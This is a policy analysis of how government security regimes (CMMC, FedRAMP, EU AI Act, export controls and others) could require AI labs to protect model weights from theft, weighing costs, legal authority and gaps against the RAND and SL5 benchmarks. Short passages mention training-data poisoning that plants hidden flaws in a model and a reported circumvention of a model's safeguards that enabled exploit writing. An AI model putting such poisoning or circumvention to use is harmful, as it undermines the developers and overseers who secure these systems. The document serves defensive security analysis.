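With a 10% margin, a company that spends $102,000 on compliance every three years needs about $340,000 a year in defense sales to cover that expense. If the true cost is SBA's $593,800, it needs nearly $2 million. A machine shop that sells the Pentagon $500,000 of parts a year would stay at the lower cost and leave at the higher one, so how many suppliers will leave depends heavily on the cost of compliance, which is still disputed.

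Companies that sell little to the Pentagon or have good commercial customers are the most likely to leave. Some of them may be the innovative firms the department wants to attract. But when a company that can't afford to protect weapons drawings leaves, there is also one fewer place from which someone could steal them.

The way contractors recover their costs makes it harder for new suppliers to enter. According to CSIS, a company whose contract reimburses its expenses may be able to charge some security costs to the government, while one with a fixed-price contract must include them in its bid price. A newcomer must pay for systems, training and an assessment before it wins a contract. CSIS suggests ten-year loans that companies would repay through their contract rates. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover CMMC costs.

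### Costs under DORA

DORA's costs are hard to add up because they are spread across thousands of contracts. A bank pays staff to maintain its register of technology suppliers and lawyers to add the Article 30 terms to old contracts. If its supervisor selects it for threat-led testing, it pays for that too. A supplier may have to negotiate similar terms with hundreds of customers.

Designated suppliers under DORA pay annual fees for their own oversight that depend partly on company size, whereas a small CMMC contractor pays nearly as much for a Level 2 assessment as a large one.

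### What would be expensive for an AI lab

The cost of certification would hardly matter to the largest AI labs. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, or about $2,100 a second. At that rate, it takes in enough to cover a large company's Level 2 assessment in under a minute and the one-off engineering cost of Level 3 in less than three hours. FedRAMP's average cost of about $1.5 million would also be trivial.

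Protecting model weights against a leading intelligence service would cost far more than Level 3, whose cost the Pentagon estimated for ordinary contractors. But even a hundred times the Level 3 engineering cost, or $2.1 billion, would be about an eighth of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter. That revenue also has to cover enormous computing bills, but a lab of this size could probably raise the money.

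Lost time is a more serious problem. Much of an AI lab's staff works with the models, so the lab can't confine the restrictions to a small enclave. Strict rules might let only a few people handle the weights directly and make everyone else use a monitored interface. That would suit someone testing a model's answers, but not researchers who study a model's internal workings, some of whom are trying to make it safer. Universities have a comparable problem with CMMC because, as Cummings points out, they often do defense research with partners at other institutions and in open buildings shared with teachers and students.

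An isolated computing cluster adds its own delays. Engineers can't freely download new software packages or diagnose faults from home, and the lab can't easily lend idle machines to another project. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing and employs 2,000 researchers at $1 million each. If the new rules made the researchers 5% less productive, the lab would lose $100 million a year. If the rules delayed training for two weeks and all the machines stood idle, the lab would waste about $380 million. The lab would try to use the machines for other work, so the real loss could be much smaller, but it could also lose customers to a competitor that released its model first.

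If every leading lab had to follow the same rules, complying wouldn't put any of them behind the others, though it could put them behind foreign developers. But a foreign rival could also get the finished model through theft, so refusing any delay doesn't necessarily protect a lab's lead.

### Whether security rules would entrench the largest labs

A young AI company could face the same barrier as a first-time defense contractor. At the Pentagon's CMMC Level 3 estimates for a small firm, it would spend about $3.2 million on engineering in the first year. That is 16% of revenue for a company with $20 million in sales, and a startup might have to pay it before having a product to sell. Large labs already have security departments and could press for rules that match their current practices. If assessors were scarce, a large lab could also outbid a startup for their time.

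A rule requiring developers to protect the weights of every capable model would amount to a ban on releasing those weights for anyone to download, because a developer can't publish a file and keep it secret. Customers would then have to buy access from companies that keep their models closed.

Those who doubt that the rules would entrench incumbents can point out that training a frontier model already requires so much spending on computing that a few million dollars for security is unlikely to decide who enters the market. The rules could also apply only to models above a threshold of dangerous capability, which would spare most startups. The largest labs would then carry nearly all the burden, and their smaller rivals might benefit.

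The threshold would have to depend on what a model can do rather than on its developer's size, because a dangerous model stolen from a small company does as much harm as one stolen from a large company. But as training becomes cheaper, smaller companies will build models that cross a fixed threshold, and some of them will not have a large lab's money to spend on compliance.

Shared facilities could help these companies. The Pentagon has tried this with Valion Cloud, a pilot program that gives small contractors a secure place to work, and the Army has planned a marketplace of similar services. GAO counted only 75 participants in the pilot in July 2025, so the idea remains largely unproven at scale. An AI startup would need much more computing power than a parts manufacturer, and might have to rent it from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, and so depend on a competitor to meet the security rules.

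The danger of entrenchment is therefore real, but it depends a good deal on how a government writes the rules. A capability threshold and subsidized secure computing would remove much of the danger for startups that keep their weights private. Neither would help a developer that wants to publish the weights of a model above the threshold. In that case, a government would have to choose between open competition and keeping the weights secret.

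## How far these requirements would protect model weights

A frontier AI developer that met both CMMC Level 3 and FedRAMP's High baseline (now Class D) would close many of the security gaps that criminals exploit. A foreign intelligence service determined to steal its model would probably still succeed. Both baselines omit several measures that matter mainly for protecting a very large file, such as model weights, that a company's own researchers and products use all day.

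### The attackers behind each baseline

CMMC Level 2 and FedRAMP High are based on NIST's estimates of how much harm a leak or failure would do, whoever causes it. In the previous revision of its main catalog of security controls, issued in 2013, NIST said that its baselines did not specifically address insiders or advanced persistent threats (skilled groups, often backed by states, that can stay inside a network for years). Organizations that faced these attackers had to add their own controls.

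CMMC Level 3 is the exception, because NIST wrote the supplement behind it to address advanced persistent threats. RAND expected less of it, calling it useful against persistent attackers who don't work for a state. RAND's SL4 list includes FedRAMP High alongside much more demanding items, such as a security team of about 100 people. For SL5, RAND called for protection equivalent to the government's for Top Secret intelligence, and neither program provides that.

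### The draft SL5 standard and NIST's overlays

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, published the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this doesn't commit either company to following it.

The task force wrote the standard as an overlay on NIST Special Publication 800-53, the catalog of controls that FedRAMP uses. An overlay adds instructions to existing controls and fills in their blanks, so a company that already follows the catalog can see what more it must do. This version covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as new buildings and chips. The complete SL5 standard would have FedRAMP High as its bottom layer, because it would build on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud services that handle secret information. According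 to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, Impact Level 6 consists of FedRAMP High and three further sets of requirements, each of which overrides the earlier ones where they conflict.

In August 2025, NIST also proposed a series of overlays for AI systems, including one for AI developers. Regulators could use these as ready-made text, but an overlay is not binding until a contract or regulation requires it.

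NIST has gaps to fill. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's SL2 to SL4 lists with NIST's catalog and four other standards. Several important measures had no explicit counterpart, including monitoring how people interact with the weights and having testers regularly try to steal them.

### Six protections compared

The table compares the three baselines with six protections that RAND or the SL5 Task Force considers important for weights. Level 3 includes everything in Level 2.

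| Protection | CMMC Level 2 | CMMC Level 3 | FedRAMP High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on who can read or copy the weights | In part: least privilege | In part: adds limits on which devices people can use | In part: least privilege and regular reviews |
| Hardware that protects the weights during use | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| A cap on outgoing data | In part: control and monitoring of connections, but no cap | In part: adds isolation and controlled transfers, but no cap | In part: adds measures to prevent data theft, but no cap |
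| Deep, repeated vetting of staff | In part: screening before access | In part: adds a response to adverse information | In part: screening and rescreening according to the job's risk |
| Data centers built to resist spies | In part: controlled entry, escorts and logs | In part: adds nothing to Level 2 | In part: adds alarms, surveillance and separate control of the computer rooms |
| Trustworthy chips and software | Not required | In part: supply-chain risk assessments and a plan | In part: supplier reviews and checks for tampering and counterfeits |

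"In part" covers a wide range of protection. A locked server room and a room shielded against electronic eavesdropping both count as physical security, but only the shielded room would hinder an intelligence service.

### Who can read the weights

Under RAND's SL3 list, employees access the weights through reviewed software. Even someone training a model further can often do that work through software that returns only limited results.

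RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, with limits on the output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Copying the full weights would need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

The principle of least privilege also favors restricting access to the weights, but it doesn't limit how many people can have it. A lab could give 1,000 researchers direct access and tell an assessor that their jobs require it. None of the three baselines requires a second person to approve copying the weights.

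Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A lab that restricted access would have to replace many popular debugging and research tools because they need the full weights.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights helps the defender. If hardware limits how much data can leave the machines that hold them, a thief needs a long time to get the file out:

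time to copy = useful size of the weights ÷ permitted output per year

For SL4, RAND suggests capping all output at, for example, 5% of the weights' size per year, so that copying the whole file would take 20 years. But a thief may not need the whole file, because a model can still perform decently with each weight shortened to four bits, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size is a tenth of the actual size or less, which reduces the 20 years to at most two.

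The cap also restricts customers. For a one-terabyte model, a cap of 5% a year allows 50 gigabytes, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. That is roughly 400 tokens of text a second, far too little for a popular chatbot. A lab could spread the service over many machines with separate caps, but an intruder who reached several of them could take a different part of the weights from each. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure, which some thought extremely useful and others thought both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

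The SL5 draft avoids the problem by covering a lab's development work and internal use of its models on a network with no outside connections. It is written for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research and earns less of its money from serving customers. The draft suggests saving bandwidth by, for instance, removing a model's reasoning text before an answer leaves the protected area. A lab that wants to sell the same model to the public would need another solution.

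CMMC and FedRAMP rely on controlling connections and monitoring traffic. Monitoring can miss a slow or disguised transfer, but a hardware cap on the rate of outbound data slows a theft even if nobody notices it. A cap does little to protect a lab's research ideas, which take up much less data than the weights and, according to RAND, are far harder to contain.

### Hardware that protects weights during use

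Encryption can protect a file in storage and in transit, and all three baselines cover both. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the computer around the chip may then be able to read them. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware that outsiders can't inspect. RAND adds that, to keep the weights secret, this area must run only approved code that can't output the weights or their key.

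RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, but the technology is not ready for SL5. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor, and commercial designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks. An intruder might also combine several approved operations to leak data that none of them would reveal alone.

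Chipmakers have to add the missing features before they finish a chip's design, and developing them takes years. If a government required these features now, no lab could buy a chip that had them.

### Staff and buildings

A company seeking CMMC Level 2 must screen people before giving them access to sensitive systems, but it can decide how thoroughly. RAND's SL3 list calls for background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. At SL4, a lab would also monitor some employees and vet its investors, who might press it to give someone access.

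The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. A lab would interview people in the top two levels, along with their references. It would rescreen its most trusted employees every 13 months, less often than RAND suggests for SL3, but would monitor them intensively in between.

Even good vetting has limits. RAND warns that a foreign agent could approach an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast and pretend to represent people who want to slow it down. A private employer also has fewer sources than a government investigator. The draft leaves open whether private vetting could ever be enough for SL5, or whether the government would have to take part.

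Securing buildings raises fewer unanswered questions, though it takes a lot of money and time. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two locked or staffed barriers between public areas and the machines, frequent searches for intruders, and regular searches for hidden devices. The SL5 draft is much stricter and draws on the rules for rooms where the government handles its most secret intelligence. Nobody could bring in a wireless device, and at least two authorized people would have to be present at all times.

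The equipment racks that hold the most sensitive models would also need shielding, because computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. The draft calls for 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. Neither CMMC nor FedRAMP High requires this kind of shielding.

### Chips, software and training data

FedRAMP High comes closest to RAND's benchmarks on supply chain security. A provider must review its suppliers, guard against tampering and look for counterfeit parts. The SL5 draft includes several of the same NIST controls but applies them to AI chips. A lab would test a sample of the chips before accepting them, for example to confirm that they won't run unapproved code.

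RAND's SL4 list also includes auditing the code in all hardware, and RAND described graphics chips and network cards as particularly large gaps. It doubted that popular machine-learning software would pass a strict review, because each package depends on so many others. A lab would have to secure all of that code or write its own.

The SL5 Task Force's draft treats training data as another supply that an attacker could contaminate, for example by planting text on the internet that gives a model a hidden flaw. The draft requires labs to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it before use, but acknowledges that no available screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

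### The copy on the training cluster

All of these protections can fail if they cover only some copies of the weights. Suppose a lab trains a model on its own cluster, where its researchers continue to experiment with it. The lab then places a copy in a government cloud with FedRAMP High authorization, and agencies start using it. The third-party assessor has examined the cloud service but not the training cluster, which holds the same weights.

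Mitch and colleagues note that labs already serve agencies through approved clouds without applying the full set of controls to their own development environments. FedRAMP allows this because federal data determines the assessment boundary, and a thief who copies the weights from the training cluster gets none of that data. But someone who altered the model during training could affect the answers that agencies receive. An assessor could therefore have a reason to ask how the lab protects the model from changes, but not how it keeps the model secret.

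CMMC would leave a similar gap if the lab did its defense work in a separate enclave.

The effect on the overall risk can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 0.5% chance per year of stealing the copy in the government cloud and a 10% chance of stealing the one on the training cluster. If the two are independent, the chance of losing the model is:

1 − (0.995 × 0.90) ≈ 10.4%

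Making the government cloud perfectly secure would lower the overall risk to the weights only to 10%, while halving the risk at the training cluster would lower it to about 5.5%. A lab could therefore pay for a demanding assessment and remain almost as exposed as before.

RAND considered five settings in which a lab must protect a model: training, research, internal use, public service, and use on another organization's machines. It recommends keeping all copies in a few central, monitored places. At SL3, it also recommends that no third-party service have access to the weights. A lab that sells its model through another company's cloud would need some way to meet that condition, perhaps hardware that shuts out the cloud company's staff.

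### What is known about labs' security

The labs' published commitments in 2025 were hard to compare. When Anthropic strengthened its protections that May, it said it had more than 100 security controls, meant mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. They included two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, which both go beyond what CMMC and FedRAMP High require.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's scale. Its recommendations ranged from SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks to SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 framework described a "High" security standard, but not which attackers it should stop, and left a stricter "Critical" standard for later. Mitch and colleagues found that labs' frameworks drew on a patchwork of standards, some not technical.

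Commitments also don't show what a lab has done. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centers and weights, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops and other hardware, but expected the practice to decline. A lab that did this would fail even RAND's SL2 benchmark, which allows weights only on servers.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis written after Anthropic developed its Mythos models, rates the security of frontier AI companies more favorably, as broadly equivalent to SL3. It still considers that too weak for models whose hacking abilities may rival those of some of the most sophisticated attackers. Labs may have improved between the two accounts, or the second may hide large differences between companies, but no public audit settles the question.

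Public reports of intrusions don't show how well these requirements would protect weights either. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen names, email addresses and other details of some business customers from Mixpanel, an outside analytics company. The attacker did not enter OpenAI's systems or take any weights. But a lack of announced thefts would prove little, because the most capable attackers often stay hidden for years. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

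### The case for ordinary baselines

Many successful attacks use ordinary methods. RAND cites a Google Cloud report that attributed nearly half of the security incidents on customers' accounts to weak passwords and found that state attackers also exploited such passwords. From 2015 to 2018, attackers using the SamSam ransomware broke into systems through flaws that were known by 2012. Lapsus$, a group whose members included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung partly by tricking employees.

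CMMC Level 2 and FedRAMP address all of these weaknesses. If a government required labs to meet either baseline on every system that holds weights, including the training cluster, it could remove many easy ways in without waiting for new chips. It could also start soon, because the requirements and assessors already exist. RAND's experts strongly agreed that good security foundations matter, since a security team needs them before more advanced measures can work.

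This is a good argument for starting with the baselines, but less so for relying on them alone. Strong passwords don't stop a bribed engineer, and an attacker can exploit a software flaw without entering a well-guarded building. A leading state may also know of dozens of flaws that the software's makers haven't discovered. RAND therefore recommends two layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each able to hold if all the others fail.

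The distinction between ordinary and exceptional attackers may not last long either. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. A lab that prepared only for today's criminals could face much more skilled ones before it had built a shielded data center or obtained suitable chips. RAND generally advises labs to complete one security level before investing in the next, but says those that need to climb several levels within a few years should start the advanced measures that take longest while still working on the basics.

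## Procurement contracts or statutes: the legal basis for binding an AI lab

NIST's catalogs, RAND's benchmarks and the draft SL5 standard are not binding until a government gives them legal force. As of December 2026, governments had several legal powers they could use to do this, but none did everything a regime for securing model weights would need.

| Power | Whom it reaches | What it covers | How officials make or withdraw it | Sanction | Can a lab decline? |
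|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Labs that sell to the government | The contract work and whatever the buyer can tie to it | Contract terms and purchasing rules; a memorandum can suspend them | Lost contract; fraud liability for false statements | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer the most capable models in the EU | The model and its physical infrastructure | Legislation | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Only by staying out of the EU market |
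| California and New York laws | Large developers active in those states | Mainly what a developer publishes about its own practices | State legislation; Congress could override it | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Hardly |
| Export controls | Anyone who sends a controlled item abroad or gives it to a foreign national | The transfer | A public rule or a private letter | Refused licenses, fines, prison | Only by making no such transfers |
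| Facility clearance | Companies that do classified work | People, places and systems that handle classified information | A decision by the government's security agency | Loss of the clearance | Yes |
| Supply-chain designation | A named supplier | Use of its products in Pentagon work | A decision by the defense secretary | Exclusion | No |
| Voluntary framework of June 2026 | Developers that join | Government access to models with strong hacking abilities | Executive order | None in the order | In law, yes |

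### The government as a customer

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government may choose its suppliers and set its terms much as a private buyer does. Officials can therefore put security requirements in a contract without waiting for a new law. FedRAMP ran for 11 years on a White House memorandum before Congress wrote it into statute. Congress can also speed up this process, as it did in Section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI suppliers.

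The government's power to bind contractors through procurement weakens as the requirements become less related to the purchase. In 2021 President Biden used the government's purchasing authority to make contractors require COVID-19 vaccination. The federal appeals court in Atlanta held the next year that he had probably exceeded that authority, which Congress had granted to make government buying economical and efficient. Other courts split on the question.

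A clause requiring a lab to secure its training cluster would have a closer connection to the purchase, at least insofar as it protected the model from tampering. The connection is weaker for preventing theft, because a stolen copy doesn't change the answers that agencies get. The Pentagon could reply that an enemy could search a stolen copy for weaknesses to exploit in the military's version.

A lab that dislikes the terms of a procurement contract can refuse the work. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract is worth a little over 1% of what the company took in during the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Pentagon has much less leverage over such a company than over a machine shop that depends on defense orders.

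Mitch and colleagues sketched a version of FedRAMP for AI developers and rated it medium on both security and likely compliance. Labs could stay out of it, and the government might have to soften its requirements to keep them in. They rated a regime created by Congress high on both, but it would put the heaviest burden on industry. These ratings are judgments, since neither regime exists.

Contract rules are also easy to reverse. Two memoranda halted CMMC's outside audits on a single day, after the department had spent nearly four years writing the rules. Tightening a contract takes longer than loosening it because suppliers readily agree to remove an obligation, but to add one the government usually has to offer something in return or wait for the next contract.

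### Laws that already cover model weights

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a direct legal duty to protect weights. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Because the duty concerns the model itself, it can cover a training cluster that CMMC and FedRAMP would not.

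The Act doesn't define "adequate." A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show compliance. A developer that signs must set a security goal naming the attackers it intends to stop, which must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders. That minimum is roughly SL3, although a developer that expects states to attack must plan for them too. The Code calls for a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and for encryption of the weights in storage and in transit. It also expects signatories to report a serious breach, such as a theft of weights, within five days.

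Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused to. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and show in some other way that its security is adequate. The code's security commitments don't apply to a model if the weights of a more capable one are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models, fining developers, and ordering them to restrict or withdraw models. A company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of about €1.1 billion, around six times the most it could owe in daily penalties under DORA. Unlike DORA's overseers, the Commission can also fine a developer for inadequate security itself.

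The EU AI Act has two gaps that matter for national security. First, it excludes AI systems used solely for military, defense or national security purposes. Second, its duties apply to developers that place a model on the EU market. A lab that keeps its most capable model for its own researchers might therefore argue that Article 55 doesn't yet cover it, even though that model could be the one a foreign intelligence service most wants to steal.

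California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. A developer that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance. The state doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a lab with modest plans could comply by describing them accurately and carrying them out.

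The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A lab must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a model and used it quietly, California might therefore never hear about it.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows the same approach. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

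The federal government may still override both laws. President Trump signed an order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but it "does not itself preempt, repeal, or invalidate any state AI law," according to the law firm Baker Botts. The order led to a Justice Department task force that challenges such laws in court. By June 2026, Congress also had a bipartisan discussion draft that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to another law firm, Pillsbury.

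### What Congress could add

A federal statute could bind a lab even if it sold nothing to the government, and could cover every copy of its weights. Mitch and colleagues outline a version in which a new institute in the Commerce Department would sort developers by risk, approve their security plans and inspect them in person. Government hackers would test the developers' defenses. The institute could fine a company that did not comply and eventually suspend its operations.

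Congress has not passed such a law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* mentions two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the risks from frontier models. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The power to block a release would not by itself make a lab protect a model it kept in-house.

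A statute would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections either way. The risk of being struck down is greatest for a law that stops developers from publishing weights. Requiring a company to guard weights it already wants to keep secret does not restrict anything it wants to say.

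### The export rule that borrowed FedRAMP High

In January 2025, the executive branch came close to using its power over exports to set a security standard for model weights. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule created the first controls on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. It also changed the terms for companies seeking a standing authorization to receive advanced chips at data centers abroad.

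The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, took much of its text for those data centers from FedRAMP. A company had to meet security requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, plus nine more controls from the NIST catalog that FedRAMP uses. Every year, a FedRAMP-accredited assessor that had already certified a cloud provider at the High level had to attest that the company met these requirements.

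The bureau also fixed one of FedRAMP's main weaknesses for this purpose, its focus on federal data. The rule required companies to treat advanced weights themselves as information whose loss would do severe harm, keep them on machines that no other organization used, and run a program to detect insider threats.

The rule limited outgoing data as well. The company had to work out how much data each interface to the weights needed to send, and cap it at that rate. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed one, such as the kind customers use to send a model questions. For a one-terabyte model, the dividing line works out at:

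1 terabyte ÷ 6 months ≈ 63 kilobytes per second

This is about 40 times the flow RAND's SL4 example would allow, and a company could exceed it if the interface was narrow enough. The rule was therefore much easier to follow while running a commercial service, but it relied more on reviewers to spot ways of stealing the model.

These conditions applied to companies that wanted the authorization. They did not oblige a lab to secure weights it kept on its own cluster in the United States, and they expressly left developers free to publish weights.

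The conditions were never really tested. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying with most of the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the press release was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the diffusion rule had still not been formally rescinded at that point, and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it because the government has five years to bring a case.

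GAO's decision didn't make Commerce enforce anything. A published regulation is harder to repeal than a contract memorandum, but an administration can get much the same result by no longer enforcing it.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Export controls also allow the government to act within a day. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. The government was reportedly worried that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

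Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls altogether at the end of the month, less than three weeks after they began, following a review with the company, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

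Commerce had often used such private letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

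Mayer Brown identifies two weak points in the letter's legal basis. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

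If this reading of the law survives, few frontier labs could avoid the license requirement, because they employ foreign nationals and sell to customers around the world. Commerce could then require good security as a condition of each license, much as the diffusion rule did for foreign data centers. But the June letter dealt with who could use the models, not how well Anthropic guarded the weights, and a license requirement alone doesn't stop a spy from stealing them.

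### Clearances for classified work

A company needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified information on its own premises. The government examines the company's ownership for foreign influence, vets its senior managers and requires a program to detect insider threats. These checks cover several risks that concern RAND at the higher security levels. The diffusion rule also applied the clearance system's test for foreign ownership to data center operators.

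A clearance, like a CMMC assessment, applies mainly to the part of a business that does the government's work, so it might not cover the copy of the weights on a lab's training cluster.

Officials can't close this gap just by classifying the weights. Under the executive order on classification, the government may classify only information that it owns, controls, produced or commissioned. A model that a company trained with its own money and data generally doesn't qualify. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act can treat as secret even when a private scientist works it out independently. Congress would probably have to pass a similar law for model weights, and an attempt to classify privately developed models would meet strong constitutional objections.

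### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, but the department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricted the military's use of Claude and barred defense contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. These consequences went well beyond losing the sale, which is normally the worst that can happen to a company that rejects a customer's terms.

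The department relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August 2026. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to consider it a national security risk to keep building Claude into its systems, Press Rundown reported. The majority found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

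The second case, described in Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. A D.C. Circuit panel held that the defense secretary could lawfully use the act to exclude Anthropic immediately on urgent national security grounds. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

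In asking the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American businesses open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors.

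The government's argument has some merit, since a military that depends on a supplier has a legitimate interest in knowing that the supplier will not restrict or change the product at a critical moment. But the military could address that concern by no longer buying from the supplier. A designation also takes away the supplier's sales to other companies, which makes it a much harsher penalty than losing a contract.

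The power to keep a company's products out of the Pentagon's supply chain would be a poor way to improve the security of model weights, even if the courts uphold it, because it doesn't require the company to fix anything. If the Pentagon excluded a lab for weak security, the lab's weights would be as easy to steal as before, and the Pentagon would have given up its leverage as a customer.

### Whether cooperation has become licensing

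Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that relied on cooperation. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release.

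In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. He makes the argument most fully in his work for the Center for American Progress. In June, the government forced Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

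Federal purchasing is part of this pressure. Conner also believes OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind when it signed its own Pentagon contract. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* says labs may have little commercial choice but to join the framework if participation comes to be expected for federal contracts or funding.

Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum reached a similar view. Three weeks after Trump signed the order, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Its author had predicted an involuntary approval system when the order was signed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the arrangement the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came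 after release.

According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't provide approvals for private companies' releases. But the same story, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models.

The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that the order contains no binding commitments and that companies can choose when and how to take part. Releasing a model without consulting the government is not in itself illegal, whereas operating a nuclear plant without a license is. An article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a real permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. OpenAI described its limited launch as a short-term step and released the model more widely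 within weeks.

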